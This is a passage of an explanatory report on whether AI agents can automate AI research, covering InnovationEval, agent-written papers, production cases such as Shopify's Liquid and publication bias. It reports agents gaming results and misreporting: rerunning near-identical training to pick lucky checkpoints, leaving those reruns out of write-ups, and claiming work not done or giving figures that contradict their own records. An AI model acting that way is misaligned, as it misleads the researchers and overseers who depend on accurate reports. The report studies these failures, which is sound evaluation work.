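Many of these tasks can be solved by combining and tuning known methods. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes InnovationEval, a test by the research institute Epoch AI of whether agents can make a new discovery. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 GPU-hours to develop a new way of training a language model after its initial training. The target was the gain from SDPO, a recent method developed by humans in which a model learns from its own mistakes. Neither agent had seen the SDPO paper.

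Fable 5 made no real improvement. By a generous estimate, Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but its method made training much slower. Its share falls to 15% when the comparison uses similar training times and counts only the gain made within the rules. Owen and Bye think even this gain came from methods Sol had already learned.

Both agents reported more than they had achieved. When progress stalled, they repeated nearly identical training runs and used the best results. Fable 5 said its reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints". It mentioned them only briefly in its write-up, and Sol left them out. Chen and colleagues also caught agents rerunning the same model in the hope of a lucky score, which one agent called "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". These reruns accounted for 26 of the 39 cases of cheating among 1,601 methods.

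Newer models that had probably been trained on the SDPO paper also failed to match its result, as did Fable 5 when the researchers gave it the text. The agents therefore had trouble making a known idea work, as well as coming up with ideas.

Jaffe and Sherburn's compute multiplier of 2.3, which seems to conflict with these results, came from comparing models with experts working on the same problems. InnovationEval instead compares agents with one published success. Many human projects with 3,000 GPU-hours would also fail to produce a method as good as SDPO, and most of those failures are never published. The InnovationEval result shows that these agents could not reliably produce such a method when asked, but it doesn't show that a typical researcher could, and it covers only one method.

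Agents make misleading claims on other tasks too. In *Into the Unknown* (Welleck, 2026), nine agents each wrote 15 follow-up papers on open problems in fields such as quantum computing and materials science. None of the 135 papers met all the conditions set by the scientists who supplied the problems. An integrity check found faults in 114 of them, most often claims of work that the agent had not done or numbers that contradicted its own records. A reader who sees only the agent's paper would miss such faults.

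### Production cases and published successes

Company reports cover real software but usually lack a control. The programmer Simon Willison describes how Shopify's chief executive, Tobias Lütke, used a variant of autoresearch on Liquid, the company's open-source software for filling in web-page templates. After about 120 automated experiments, Liquid processed the benchmark templates 53% faster and made 61% fewer memory allocations. Along with the speed benchmark, the agent ran the existing tests, which guard against changes that make the program faster but its output wrong.

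A case like this can show that an agent is able to find a useful improvement in mature software. Liquid's code is public, so other people can repeat the measurement on their own templates. But the case can't show how much the loop contributed, because nobody tested what an engineer or 120 independent attempts could achieve in the same two days. Shopify's customers may see a smaller speedup than the one measured, because filling in templates is only part of loading a page.

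Large public contests give a better record of what people had already achieved. Prime Intellect let agents search for ways to train a small language model in fewer steps. The agents used 14,000 GPU-hours on about 10,000 runs. Their best recipe reached the target validation loss in 2,930 steps, while the best human recipe took 2,990. After so many runs, the value of a 2% lead depends on how much the number of steps varies between identical runs.

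Published cases are also a selected sample. Suppose 20 companies try a research agent on their software. Seventeen find nothing useful and don't publish, while the other three announce speedups of 30%, 50% and 53%. The announced speedups average 44%, but the average over all 20 companies is under 7%. A reader who relied on the announcements would expect far too much, even if every figure were correct. If each company reports the best of its own noisy measurements, the announced figures will also tend to be too high, an effect known as the winner's curse.

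METR's *Q* (2026) tracked records on seven optimization problems over time, including image classification, file compression and a chess program. These records depend less on who chooses to publish a success story. LLMs had contributed to the records in two of the seven, but none showed a clear acceleration. METR contrasts this with a January 2026 report, whose researchers reported advances on all five problems they attempted. Both findings can be true, since agents can set individual records without yet changing the long-term rate of progress. A change in the trend may also not have been visible yet when METR published its note in August 2026.

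Research agents could make it easier to measure how selectively results are published. Wen and colleagues observe that scientists usually publish only their final successes, while agents record every failed experiment by default. If a company published all of those logs, including the ones from searches that found nothing, outsiders could calculate how often the method works.
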